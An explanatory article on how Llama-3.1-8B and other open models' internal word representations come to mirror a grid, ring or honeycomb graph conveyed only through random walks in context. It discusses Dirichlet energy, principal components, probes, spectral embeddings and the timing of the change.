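# How language models' word representations come to match a graph described only in their context

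## What is the experiment, and what does it show?

In-context representation learning is a change in a large language model's internal vectors as the model reads, with no further training. Researchers label the points of a grid or a ring with ordinary words, such as *apple* and *sand*, and give the model a long sequence of words that follows the links between the points. The text never describes the shape, but after enough of it, the model's vectors for the words form an arrangement that resembles the grid or the ring. *Structured In-Context Task Representations* (Park et al., 2024), a workshop paper, first reported the effect. *ICLR* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025), short for "in-context learning of representations", gave the full account that later work builds on.

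The effect interests researchers because a model normally arranges words by what it learned in training. Here, a thousand or so words of context are enough to change that arrangement, though they are very little compared with the training. The only evidence in them of a new relationship between *apple* and *house* is that the two words repeatedly appear next to each other. Researchers disagree about what the new arrangement does for the model. The model may use it to predict the next word, or it may be a by-product of a simpler operation that makes the prediction.

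### Tokens, layers and attention heads

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. After each token, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Most of the experiments use Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The model can still learn from what it reads while these parameters stay fixed. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, describe this ability, called in-context learning, as the temporary adoption of new behavior from examples or descriptions in the context.

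Llama-3.1-8B is a transformer, a stack of layers that work on one vector for each token of the text. That vector is the residual stream. In this model it holds 4,096 numbers, and it begins as a fixed entry that the model looks up for the token, so every *apple* in the text starts out the same. Each of the 32 layers then adds something to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step from one layer to the next as

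$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and the two added terms come from the layer's attention heads and from its feed-forward network. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the current position into probabilities for the next token. A word's representation at layer 26 is simply the residual stream at that word's position after layer 26 has made its addition.

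Attention heads are the only parts that carry information between positions, since the feed-forward network works on each position alone. A head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, then adds some information from those with the largest weights to the current residual stream. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats retrieving information from previous tokens' residual streams as a head's fundamental function. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each layer, 1,024 in all, and none can access later words. The vector for the fortieth *apple* can therefore differ from the first only because of what attention has brought in from earlier words, and any trace of a grid in it must also come through attention.

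### A walk over sixteen words

For their main example Park and colleagues took sixteen common words with no obvious relation to one another and put them at random on a 4 by 4 grid:

```
row 1:   apple   bird   car     egg
row 2:   house   milk   plane   opera
row 3:   box     sand   sun     mango
row 4:   rock    math   code    phone
```

Two words are neighbors if they stand side by side or one above the other. Diagonals do not count. A program then wanders over the grid: it starts at some word, moves to one of that word's neighbors with equal probability for each, and writes down every word it reaches. The walk that Park and colleagues print begins

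*apple bird milk sand sun plane opera*

and could go on *mango phone code sun*, or turn straight back to *plane*, since the next step depends only on the current word. This string of words is all the model gets. Each word is a single token when a space precedes it, which keeps the bookkeeping simple: one step of the walk, one token, one vector per layer.

Park and colleagues call the task in-context graph tracing. The model has to give a neighbor of the last word. The actual next word is a randomly chosen neighbor, so even a perfect model can only divide its probability among the neighbors. After *opera*, these are *egg*, *plane* and *mango*. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, independently repeated the experiment with walks of 1,400 tokens and found that Llama-3.1-8B comes to put about 90% of its probability on neighbors of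 the last word.

The grid contains 24 links, and the walk can cross each in either direction, which makes 48 possible steps. Over a long walk, all 48 are equally frequent. A context of 1,400 tokens therefore gives the model about 29 examples of each step on average, compared with about eight in 400 tokens and about four in 200. The words are less evenly spread. A corner word has two neighbors and an inner word has four, so the walk passes through each inner word twice as often as through each corner word.

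### From activations to a picture

After 1,400 tokens the model has computed 1,400 vectors at every layer, and dozens of them belong to *apple*. No two are quite alike, because each *apple* came at the end of a different stretch of the walk. To get a single point per word, Park and colleagues pick a layer, look back over the last 50 tokens, and average all the vectors at positions where the word occurs:

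$$h_\tau^\ell = \frac{1}{|P_\tau|} \sum_{t \in P_\tau} h_t^\ell$$

Here $\tau$ is the word, $\ell$ the layer, and $P_\tau$ the set of positions within the 50-token window that hold the word. If the text is shorter than 50 tokens, the window covers all of it. Averaging keeps what the recent occurrences of a word have in common and reduces much of the variation that comes from the different routes leading to them. The short window avoids mixing vectors from the beginning of a long text, when the model had seen hardly any of the grid, with vectors from the end.

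Fifty tokens are not many for sixteen words. A corner word such as *phone* appears only about twice in a typical window and sometimes not at all, in which case it has no average and cannot be plotted. Park and colleagues avoid this by running sixteen walks over the same grid, each starting from a different word. Together the walks cover every word at the first token, so all the averages can be computed from the start. This is no longer guaranteed once the starting words have dropped out of the window, but a gap is then very unlikely, because sixteen windows of 50 tokens hold 800 tokens, including about 33 occurrences of each corner word.

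The result is sixteen points in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Researchers use principal component analysis to plot them in two dimensions. The first principal component is the direction along which the points spread out most, and the second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first. The picture shows each word's position along these two directions. The procedure receives only the averages, with no information about the grid, and researchers draw the links between neighbors afterwards. Nothing in the procedure fixes *apple* at the top left, so a grid may appear rotated or mirrored.

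If a grid appears, differences in graph position must be among the largest differences between the words' average vectors. A structure can also be present without appearing in the usual plot, because it can lie in the third and fourth components, as it does when Park and colleagues use the days of the week as labels. They acknowledge that two-dimensional plots of high-dimensional data can mislead, so they also measure the Dirichlet energy, which is low when the vectors of neighboring words are close together.

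The 50-token window seems to have been chosen for convenience. Arditi averaged over the last 200 positions instead and also got a grid. Ransome replicated the experiment in a post on a personal blog, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, and objected that a fixed window gives some words many more vectors to average than others. Ransome instead averaged over the last four occurrences of each word, leaving out any word that had not yet appeared. This made the plots steadier, and they still showed the grid in runs of 900 tokens.

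### The grid, the ring and the honeycomb

Park and colleagues plot the sixteen words' average vectors at layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B after 200, 400 and 1,400 tokens. As the context grows, neighbors on the grid become neighbors in the plot, and by 1,400 tokens the rows and columns are easy to make out. The plotted grid bulges in the middle and is cramped around the edge. Park and colleagues attribute this to word frequency, because the four inner words come up more often in the walk and the vectors reflect how often a word occurs as well as its position on the grid.

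A result from a single placement of sixteen words could be due to luck, so Lepori and colleagues drew many random placements. Over 50 placements on a 5 by 5 grid, they report that distances between the averages in Gemma 3 12B, a model from Google, agreed better with distances on the grid as the context grew. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also varies the placement when testing predictions. It reruns the task on 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 grids with a new placement in each of 200 trials, and with one sequence per starting word, much as in the original batch.

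For the ring, Park and colleagues used ten fruits and vegetables, in the order apple, lettuce, grape, fig, carrot, pear, orange, onion, tomato, banana, and back to apple. This time the model reads a series of neighboring pairs instead of a walk. Each pair is picked at random, independently of the one before, giving text such as *apple banana*, *orange onion*, *fig carrot*, *grape lettuce*.

This makes half the positions in the text unpredictable. The second word of a pair is always a neighbor of the first, so a model that has picked up the ring can narrow it down to two candidates. But the first word of the next pair is unrelated to anything earlier, so context doesn't help predict it, and it is a neighbor of the preceding word only by chance, two times in ten. On the grid, the current word limits the choice at every step. Scores for the ring and the grid are therefore not quite comparable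 unless one knows which positions they include.

The jumps between pairs also add noise to the evidence. *Orange* often comes right after *onion*, but *apple* sometimes does too, merely because one pair ended and another began. Neighbors still stand out because these chance sequences are spread evenly across all ten words. If both orders within a pair are equally likely, a given neighbor follows a word about 30% of the time and a given non-neighbor about 5%. The ring also has a small advantage, since every word has exactly two neighbors, so all words appear equally often and the plot has no crowded edge.

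As the number of pairs grows, the ten averages in the plots form a circle in the order of the ring. Park and colleagues show this at 100 and 400 tokens. Lepori and colleagues also used walks for grids, and they used random pairs for straight lines of 16 or 25 words, as Park and colleagues had for the ring. For the lines, they averaged over the last 50 pairs instead of the last 50 tokens.

The third shape is a hexagonal lattice, a honeycomb in which an inner word has three neighbors. Park and colleagues track the representations for a version with 30 words, nearly twice as many as the grid, and its shape also appears in the first two components. Ransome tried several other graphs out of curiosity and recovered those as well. One of the plots looked like a two-dimensional projection of a three-dimensional figure, which suggests that two components sometimes capture only part of the structure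 in the model's representations.

### Depth, and other models

*Apple* and *orange* are close in ordinary meaning, but they stand four steps apart on the ring of fruits and vegetables, one short of the greatest possible distance. At layer 6 of Llama-3.1-8B, their average vectors lie close together. Around layer 26, they are almost at opposite ends of the circle, and the separation is clearer with a longer context. Park and colleagues take this to mean that meanings learned in training influence the earlier layers and that the context overrides them in later ones. This order is plausible because a token's vector in the residual stream starts as a fixed embedding, which carries only information from training, and each attention layer can then add information from the context.

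Later layers do not always give the better picture, however. To compare each graph numerically with an ideal drawing of it, Park and colleagues took the grid and the honeycomb from the last layer but the ring from layer 10, where they could observe it. They made a similar choice when they repeated the experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller relative of the main model; Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained further to follow instructions; and two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The plots of grids and honeycombs again come from the last layer, while those of rings come from layers 14, 10, 16 and 20 of the four models, respectively. In Llama-3.2-1B the ring appears in the second and third components, and the first reflects some other difference between the words.

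Picking the layer and the pair of components after looking at the data gives more chances to find a ring than fixing both in advance. But ten words can be arranged around a circle in 181,440 distinct orders, so a ring in the right order would be unlikely to appear by luck, however many layers and component pairs were plausibly tried.

Researchers outside the original group have also reproduced the finding. Besides the two replications on Llama-3.1-8B, Lepori and colleagues reproduced it in 2026 on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and on OLMo 2 13B, which has no connection to Meta or Google. Their results were less uniform than the original ones. In some combinations of model and graph, the structure formed early and then degraded as the context grew longer. All of these are open models of moderate size. The plots require the models' activations, which outside researchers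 cannot read from closed commercial systems.

### Familiar words, and a human precedent

Park and colleagues labeled the graph with words that the model had certainly met in training, rather than nonsense syllables, for a reason that comes from the philosophy of language. According to conceptual role semantics, a view they take from Gilbert Harman and Ned Block, a concept's meaning lies in its role among other concepts, in what it connects to and what follows from it. Their example is a new product called Strawberry. Someone who hears about it should stop thinking of fruit when the name comes up, because the word has a different role in that conversation. Unlike a nonsense syllable, *apple* already has a role, so if its vector moves toward *house* and *bird* after a thousand tokens, the context has had to counteract that role. How far the old meaning gives way is a separate question, and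 the days of the week are the hard case. The new role is also limited, since the walk conveys only which two words are next to *apple*. Whether that amounts to a new meaning depends on how much of a role one thinks a meaning needs.

The design has a precedent in neuroscience. Garvert, Dolan and Behrens (2017), in *A map of abstract relational knowledge in the human hippocampal–entorhinal cortex*, showed 23 volunteers a long series of pictures of twelve objects, in an order that followed a random walk on a graph. The volunteers only had to press a button to report which way each object was facing, and nobody told them about the graph. The next day they lay in a brain scanner while seven of the objects appeared in random order. The analysis relied on adaptation, which means that the brain responds more weakly to an object if it has just processed one that it represents in a similar way. In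 the entorhinal cortex, a region that also helps to map physical space, this effect was smaller for objects farther apart on the graph, and a two-dimensional drawing made from the signals recovered the graph's layout (the distances correlated at 0.65). None of the volunteers had noticed any pattern. In a follow-up, Baram, Nili and colleagues (2026), in *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex*, trained people on two graphs of the same shape with the objects in different places. By the second scanning session, they found a map of the shared shape that did not depend on which object was where. Park and colleagues consider the human results very similar to their own. One difference is that the volunteers were scanned a day after the walk, with the objects in random order, whereas the model's vectors come from the walk itself, where the word just before each *apple*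 is always one of its neighbors.

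## How is the match between words and graph measured?

A two-dimensional plot can show sixteen words forming a grid, but it doesn't provide a number for comparing layers, models or context lengths. Researchers therefore also compute scores from the mean word representations in all their dimensions. The usual score is the Dirichlet energy, which must be interpreted carefully because a low value can also come from vectors that have merely shrunk or merged. The Dirichlet energy also defines an ideal drawing of each graph, which principal component analysis should produce under certain assumptions.

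### Dirichlet energy

It is easiest to begin with a single number at each node, such as a temperature. If node $i$ has the value $x_i$, the energy is

$$E(x)=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,(x_i-x_j)^2$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ share a link and 0 if they do not. Only linked nodes contribute, and a difference twice as large contributes four times as much. The energy is low when the values change gradually from each node to the next.

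A word's representation has thousands of numbers instead of one, so Park and colleagues compute the energy of each dimension separately and add the results. The sum is the squared distance between the vectors of linked words:

$$E(H)=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the mean representation of word $i$ at some layer, and $H$ is the table of these vectors, one row per word.

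The sum runs over ordered pairs, so it counts every link twice, once in each direction. Other authors count each link once. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025), for example, defines the energy as $x^\top L x$, where $L$ is the graph Laplacian. This is the matrix $L=D-A$, with the number of neighbors of each node on the diagonal of $D$. Multiplying it out gives

$$x^\top L x=\sum_{\text{links}}(x_i-x_j)^2=\tfrac12 E(x)$$

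Park and colleagues define the energy with the ordered sum but drop the factor of two in their proof. This doesn't affect the proof, because doubling every energy doesn't change which arrangement has the lowest energy. From here on, the energy counts each link twice.

For example, suppose the graph is a ring of four words, *apple*, *sand*, *milk* and *car*, with *car* linked back to *apple*. Let their vectors be, in that order, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the corners of a square. The squared distance between two corners is 2 along a side and 4 along a diagonal. All four links are sides, so their squared distances add up to 8, and the energy is twice that, 16. If *apple* and *sand* swap vectors, the links from *sand* to *milk* and from *car* to *apple* become diagonals. The sum rises to 12 and the energy to 24.

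### Why the energy needs normalizing

If every vector in the example were half as long, the energy would fall from 16 to 4 with no change in the arrangement. If all four words had the same vector, the energy would be zero, its lowest possible value, but the vectors would contain no information about the ring. This trivial minimum is a familiar problem in graph neural networks, which repeatedly combine information from linked nodes. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* describes how stacking many layers of such a network can make all nodes indistinguishable as the energy falls to zero.

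Park and colleagues give reasons to think that the words' representations do not collapse to a single point in Llama. The words remain distinct in the plots, the model predicts neighbors well, and the energy never reaches zero. These observations rule out a complete collapse, but they are weaker evidence of how much of the fall in energy comes from a better arrangement and how much from a change of scale.

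Lepori and colleagues remove the scale by dividing the energy by the same sum taken over all pairs of words, linked or not:

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}$$

For the square, the denominator is 32, because the squared lengths of the four sides and two diagonals add up to 16 and each counts twice. The correct order therefore scores 0.50 and the swapped order 0.75. A random arrangement scores 0.67 on average, since four of the six pairs are links. Shrinking all the vectors by the same factor now leaves the score unchanged, and making them all identical gives zero divided by zero instead of a perfect score.

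For any graph, the value for a random arrangement is the number of links divided by the number of pairs of words, which is 0.20 for the 4 by 4 grid, 0.22 for the ring of ten and 0.125 for a line of sixteen words. A normalized energy of 0.15 would be better than chance on the grid but worse than chance on the line. Sixteen points in an evenly spaced square grid score 0.0375. A language model is unlikely to score that low, because its vectors also contain differences between words that are unrelated to the graph. If half of the variance among the words followed an even grid and the other half were unrelated to it, the score would be about 0.12.

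Park and colleagues instead standardize the vectors by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The division excludes the trivial minimum, since subtracting the mean does not change any distances. They report energy curves similar to the original ones but noisier, especially for the rings. Noise would be expected if they divide each dimension by its own standard deviation, because dimensions in which the words hardly differ then count as much as those in which they differ most. If they divided all dimensions by the same standard deviation, the standardized energy would equal Lepori and colleagues' ratio up to a constant factor.

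### Distance correlation

The energy adds up distances along links and does not depend on how the other distances are distributed. Two words at opposite corners of the grid can be as close together as two words two steps apart, as long as the total over all pairs stays the same. Lepori and colleagues therefore add a second score, the distance correlation (statisticians use this name for a different quantity). For each pair of words, they take the straight-line distance between the two vectors and the Manhattan distance between the words' places on the grid (rows apart plus columns apart). The score is the correlation between these two lists of distances.

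Suppose that all eight words in the left half of the 4 by 4 grid had one vector and all eight in the right half had another. Most of the grid's structure would be gone, but only four of the 24 links would join words with different vectors. The normalized energy would be close to that of a perfect grid, while the distance correlation would be much lower:

| Arrangement of the sixteen words | Normalized energy | Distance correlation |
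|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced square grid | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Two points, one for each half of the grid | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Random arrangement, on average | 0.20 | 0 |

Even the perfect grid has a correlation below 1, because a straight line between two diagonal corners is shorter than the path along the links.

The distance correlation has the opposite weakness. If each word on the perfect grid gets an extra component of its own, equally long for all words and at right angles to everything else, every squared distance grows by the same amount. As these components get longer, the grid accounts for less of the difference between words, so the normalized energy climbs toward the random value of 0.20, but the distance correlation stays at about 0.95. A high correlation thus means that the distances are in roughly the right order, while the energy better indicates how much of the variation follows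 the graph.

The two scores usually improve together, though not always. Lepori and colleagues describe Gemma 3 4B's learning of a 5 by 5 grid as less well behaved than their other examples, but the distance correlation still rose as the context grew longer.

### A trained probe

Both scores give the most weight to the directions in which the vectors differ most. A graph that a model encoded in a few directions of small variance would hardly affect them. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, look for such directions with a linear probe, a small model that they train to read the graph from the activations. The probe projects each word's vector to a point $z$ in two dimensions and converts the distance between two points into a probability that the words are neighbors:

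$$p_{uv}=\sigma\!\left(\beta-\lVert z_u-z_v\rVert^2\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and training sets both the projection and the offset $\beta$. Matsutani and colleagues train on 500 walks and validate on 100 others. They score the probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen pair of neighbors above a randomly chosen pair of non-neighbors. Guessing gives 0.5. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the probe scored clearly above 0.5 on five kinds of graph. With random vectors in place of the activations, it scored about 0.5. The walks were only 48 to 80 words long, so a probe can detect some of the graph in much shorter contexts than those plotted in the original experiment.

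The random vectors are a weak baseline, however. Adding the average of its neighbors' vectors to each vector would tend to bring neighbors closer together under almost any projection, and the AUROC would rise above 0.5 without a language model. The comparison shows that the activations contain information about the links, but gives little indication of how much they contain beyond traces of neighboring words.

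### The smoothest drawing of a graph

The energy also provides a way to draw a graph without choosing positions by hand. Look for the pattern of values over the nodes that has the lowest energy, and require the squares of the values to add up to 1 so that they cannot all be zero. The answer is the constant pattern, with the same value everywhere and an energy of zero. Next, look for the lowest-energy pattern at right angles to the constant one, which means that its values sum to zero. Then look for the best pattern at right angles to both, and so on. Formally, the $k$-th pattern is

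$$z^{(k)}=\arg\min_{\lVert z\rVert=1}E(z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad z\perp z^{(1)},\dots,z^{(k-1)}$$

These patterns are the eigenvectors of the Laplacian. With each link counted once, the energy of a pattern is its eigenvalue $\lambda_k$. A pattern with a low eigenvalue changes slowly across the graph, so researchers also call it a low-frequency component. A spectral embedding plots node $i$ at $(z^{(2)}_i, z^{(3)}_i)$.

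For the ring of four words, $z^{(2)}$ can be (1, 0, −1, 0) and $z^{(3)}$ can be (0, 1, 0, −1), each divided by $\sqrt2$. Together they give the coordinates of the square in the earlier example. The remaining pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1) divided by 2, switches sign at every link and has twice the energy of the other two.

For the 4 by 4 grid, $z^{(2)}$ can be a pattern that changes only from left to right, and $z^{(3)}$ the same pattern from top to bottom. The four columns then have values proportional to 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92. The rows and columns are straight, but the gap between an outer column and its neighbor is only about 70% of the gap between the two middle columns. So some of the crowding at the edge of Park and colleagues' plots also appears in the ideal drawing.

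They attributed the crowding to the frequency of the words. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, argue that frequency matters because it changes the effective graph, multiplying the weight of each link by the frequencies of the words at both ends. Since a word's frequency is proportional to its number of neighbors, a link between two inner words has a weight of 4 × 4 = 16, compared with 2 × 3 = 6 for a link at a corner. The eigenvectors of this reweighted graph look distorted in much the same way as the principal components of Llama-3.1-8B after about 2,500 tokens. Yang and colleagues compare the two drawings side by side, without a score.

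Every arrangement of the words is a mixture of the non-constant patterns. Its normalized energy is the average of those patterns' eigenvalues, weighted by each pattern's share of the variance, then divided by the number of words. On the 4 by 4 grid, the smoothest non-constant pattern alone would score 0.037 and the roughest 0.43. A falling score means that variance has moved from rougher patterns to smoother ones.

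Yang and colleagues measured this split across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, after scaling the vectors to the same total size at each layer. The overall energy fell with depth, while the energy in the smoothest patterns rose. Both can happen because even a smooth pattern has some energy, so it contributes more energy as its share of the variance grows.

### From low energy to principal components

Park and colleagues noticed that their plots resembled spectral embeddings, and they proved that this resemblance is expected if the representations minimize the energy. Their proof does not establish whether the model actually minimizes the energy.

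The proof splits the table of vectors into patterns over the words:

$$H=\sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top$$

Each $u_k$ is a pattern with one value per word, $v_k$ is the direction in activation space along which the pattern lies, and the singular value $\sigma_k$ is the pattern's size. The patterns are orthogonal to one another, and so are the directions. The theorem applies to all tables whose first $s$ singular values are at least the fixed numbers $\epsilon_1>\epsilon_2>\dots>\epsilon_s>0$, respectively. If $H$ has the lowest energy among these tables, its leading principal components are $z^{(2)}$, $z^{(3)}$ and so on, which are the smoothest non-constant patterns, starting with the smoothest.

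The first step is to rewrite the energy. The directions $v_k$ drop out, because distances between words do not depend on how the arrangement is turned in activation space, and this leaves

$$E(H)=\sum_k\sigma_k^2\,E(u_k)$$

The lower bounds rule out the trivial minimum, in which every $\sigma_k$ is zero. Each singular value with a positive energy shrinks to its bound, and those without a bound shrink to zero.

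The patterns $u_k$ must then minimize the weighted sum. Because the bounds are strictly ordered, the largest singular value must go with the lowest-energy pattern and the next largest with the next pattern, so $u_1=z^{(1)}$, $u_2=z^{(2)}$, and so on. If two bounds were equal, the minimum would determine only the plane spanned by the two patterns, not the patterns themselves.

At this stage the constant pattern, which represents the words' average vector, still comes first. Principal component analysis begins by subtracting that average, which removes the constant pattern and makes $z^{(2)}$ the first component. This leaves $s-1$ components from the $s$ patterns, so three bounds are enough for a two-dimensional plot. Park and colleagues state the theorem for one more component than their proof covers.

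The graph must also be connected. If it had two separate pieces, a pattern with a different value on each piece would have zero energy without being constant. The first component would then show only which piece a word belonged to.

What the theorem leaves unexplained is the lower bounds. They guarantee that the words stay spread out along at least two non-constant patterns, but nothing in the proof gives a reason why a language model should keep them spread out. The conclusion also holds only at the exact minimum, where every pattern without a bound has vanished. Park and colleagues therefore checked how closely the components of real activations match the prediction. They used the cosine between the two patterns, which is 1 for a perfect match, and ignored its sign because a mirrored drawing is equally good:

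| Graph | First component and $z^{(2)}$ | Second component and $z^{(3)}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.950 | 0.954 |
| Ring | 0.942 | 0.930 |
| Honeycomb | 0.745 | 0.755 |

All six values are far above chance. Two unrelated patterns would typically have a cosine of about 0.2 in absolute value over sixteen words, or about 0.15 over thirty words.

The exact values are harder to interpret, because $z^{(2)}$ and $z^{(3)}$ have the same eigenvalue on a ring and on a square grid. On the grid, a left-to-right pattern is as smooth as a top-to-bottom one, and so is any diagonal mixture of the two. The energy determines only the plane they span, not the axes within it. A perfect grid whose axes differed from the computed ones by 45 degrees would have cosines of only 0.71. Yang and colleagues slightly rotate their theoretical drawings to match the plot, and note that the equal eigenvalues justify this.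 Park and colleagues report their cosines without describing a rotation.

This does not undermine the high values. A component with a cosine of 0.95 with some pattern in the plane is at least that close to the plane itself, so the figures for the grid and the ring are lower bounds on the fit. The honeycomb's low cosines are harder to interpret. Its eigenvalues need not be equal, depending on the outline of the patch, and the components may fit poorly. But a turn of about 41 degrees within the correct plane would also give two cosines of 0.75. Telling the two cases apart would require the cosines of the first component with $z^{(3)}$ and of the second with $z^{(2)}$.

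### What a two-dimensional plot can hide

Because a plot's axes are scaled to fit the points, a grid that accounts for most of the difference between words can look the same as one that accounts for a small part of it, as long as no other pattern is larger. The normalized energy distinguishes these cases, and so would the share of the variance in the two plotted components.

Some graphs do not fit in a plane. Matsutani and colleagues include a torus, a 4 by 4 grid in which each row and each column closes into a ring. They give their probe four dimensions for it instead of two. Each ring needs two dimensions, and four patterns tie for the smoothest on this graph. A plot of two components could show any two of these patterns or a mixture, so it might not look like a torus even if the model had encoded one perfectly.

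Plots from different runs can also have different axes. Ransome compared the planes of the first two components across repeated runs in Llama-3.1-8B. The planes were very similar when the words kept their places, but when the same words were put in new places, the planes were barely more aligned than random ones, which Ransome had not expected. If plots from two runs with different placements both show a grid, they therefore share a shape but show mostly different directions of the activation space. The energy and the distance correlation depend only on distances, so they can be compared across runs without matching axes.

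Averaging each word's vectors before plotting also hides how they are distributed. Arditi, in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, took the last 200 positions of a 1,400-token walk and plotted every vector separately, in the plane computed from the averages. Each word's vectors split into clusters according to the preceding word, and each cluster tended to lie between the averages of the two words. A corner word has two possible predecessors, so it would have two clusters with its average between them, perhaps where few of its vectors lie.

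A clear grid is also weak evidence about the process that produced it. The theorem shows that minimal energy leads to spectral components, but other processes can produce the same components. Arditi gave random vectors to the sixteen nodes of a 4 by 4 grid, then added to each vector the average of its neighbors' vectors. After that single step, the first two components showed a recognizable grid.

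## How abrupt is the change as the context grows?

It is hard to tell from a finished grid how it formed, so researchers also look at when it forms. Park and colleagues describe a sudden reorganization once the model has read enough context. Such a threshold would suggest that the model infers the graph as a whole, whereas a gradual change would fit a model that learns one link at a time. Their accuracy curves do turn upward, but the paper plots context length on a logarithmic axis, which can make a gradual change look sudden. A model that copied word pairs with slowly growing confidence would produce curves of the same general shape.

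### Accuracy and energy

Rule-following accuracy is the total probability that the model gives to neighbors of the current word:

$$a_t=\sum_j A_{c_t j}\,p_t(j)$$

Here $c_t$ is the current word, $p_t(j)$ is the model's probability that word $j$ comes next, and $A$ is 1 for neighbors of the current word and 0 for other words. Suppose the graph is a chain of *apple*, *car*, *bird* and *water*, and the current word is *car*. If the model gives *apple* a probability of 0.3 and *bird* 0.2, its accuracy at that position is 0.5. The model doesn't have to divide probability equally between the neighbors, so it would score 1 if it gave *apple* a probability of 1.

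A model that divided its probability equally among the words that occur in the text would score about 0.20 on both the 4 by 4 grid and the ring of ten. On a walk, a model could score a perfect 1 without any information about the graph by always predicting the word just before the current one, which is a valid next word because the walk can turn straight back. Llama-3.1-8B's low accuracy at the start of a walk shows that it doesn't follow this rule consistently. Some of its later success could still come from the rule, because walks on the 4 by 4 grid turn straight back about a third of the time, and the model could learn this pattern from the text. The rule doesn't work on the ring's unrelated pairs.

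Park and colleagues plot accuracy and the Dirichlet energy at layers 18 and 30 for the 16-word grid, the 10-word ring and the 30-word honeycomb. Accuracy rises slowly at first and then much faster, and the energy reaches its minimum shortly before the fast rise. They report this order for all three graphs in all five models tested, and conclude that the model learns the structure of the data before it can make valid predictions.

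However, the energy minimum cannot mark when the grid is complete. Energy is already low at 25 tokens, and accuracy on the 4 by 4 grid starts to rise quickly after about 26, but the plotted grid is still taking shape between 200 and 1,400 tokens.

Some of the early fall in energy may also come from the averaging. With sixteen walks over sixteen words, each word's average contains about as many vectors as the context has tokens, until the window is full at 50. If single vectors vary independently around their word's true mean, with an expected squared distance of $s^2$ from it, an average of $k$ vectors has an expected squared distance of $s^2/k$. This adds $2s^2/k$ to the expected squared distance across every link. Between 5 and 50 tokens, that contribution shrinks by 90%, even if the underlying arrangement doesn't change. It stops shrinking after 50 tokens, so the method itself would produce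 part of an early fall followed by a minimum.

The standardized energy indicates how much change remains after removing changes of scale. In both layers of Llama-3.1-8B, it stays between roughly 0.09 and 0.13 for the grid and between roughly 0.20 and 0.24 for the ring. It can therefore fall by at most about a third on the grid and a sixth on the ring. The order of events may well be real, but the minimum is shallow on this measure and is a poor guide to when the model's representations come to match the graph.

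### Locating the break

To find where the slow phase ends, Park and colleagues fit each accuracy curve with two straight lines that meet at a point:

$$a(\ell)=\begin{cases}a_c+b_1\ln(\ell/\ell_c) & \text{if } \ell<\ell_c\\ a_c+b_2\ln(\ell/\ell_c) & \text{if } \ell\ge\ell_c\end{cases}$$

Here $\ell$ is the context length, $\ell_c$ is the break, $a_c$ is the accuracy at the break, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the slopes on either side. The fitted break is at 25.58 examples for the 16-word grid and 12.86 for the 10-word ring, or about 1.6 and 1.3 examples per word.

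They repeated this on square grids of every size from 4 by 4 to 19 by 19 (16 to 361 words), on eleven rings of 10 to 1,000 words, and on honeycombs of 48, 70, 126 and 286 words. Larger graphs have later breaks, and the break follows a power law:

$$\ell_c = C\,n^{\alpha}$$

where $n$ is the number of words. Park and colleagues do not discuss the value of the exponent $\alpha$, although it would help to tell possible explanations apart. They also describe the law as a power of $m$, which they use both for the side of the grid and for the number of nodes. A grid of side $m$ has $m^2$ nodes, so an exponent of 2 in the side is an exponent of 1 in the number of words.

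The paper's descriptions of the break are inconsistent. The appendix calls it an "abrupt, discontinuous change" in performance, while the caption to the main accuracy plot describes the model as *continuously* developing its representation of the task. The main text compares the break to a second-order phase transition, which in physics is a change where a quantity doesn't jump but its slope does. Boiling water is a first-order transition because its density jumps.

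The two-line fit can't settle which description is right. The fitted lines always meet at a kink, with no jump, so the fit will give a break even for a smooth curve. There would be evidence for a real kink if two lines fit better than a smooth S-shaped curve with the same number of parameters.

### Perfect copying as a baseline

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) notes that predicting the next step of a random walk essentially means learning a table of probabilities. For the 4 by 4 grid, the table has one row per word and 48 nonzero entries. A model could fill it in by remembering which words followed each word, without needing a map. Induction heads, which attend to the words that followed earlier occurrences of the current word, could do this by copying those words.

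Park and colleagues consider this possibility and compare Llama with two imaginary copiers. The one-shot copier scores 1 if the current word has already occurred in the context and 0 if it has not. They assume that each of the $n$ words is equally likely at every position, whatever came before. The chance that a given word is missing from one position is then $(n-1)/n$, and the chance that it is missing from all $\ell$ positions is this number to the power $\ell$. The copier's expected accuracy is

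$$p_1(\ell)=1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{\ell}$$

The two-shot copier needs two earlier occurrences. Its accuracy is lower by the probability of exactly one occurrence, which can be at any of the $\ell$ positions:

$$p_2(\ell)=p_1(\ell)-\ell\cdot\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{\ell-1}$$

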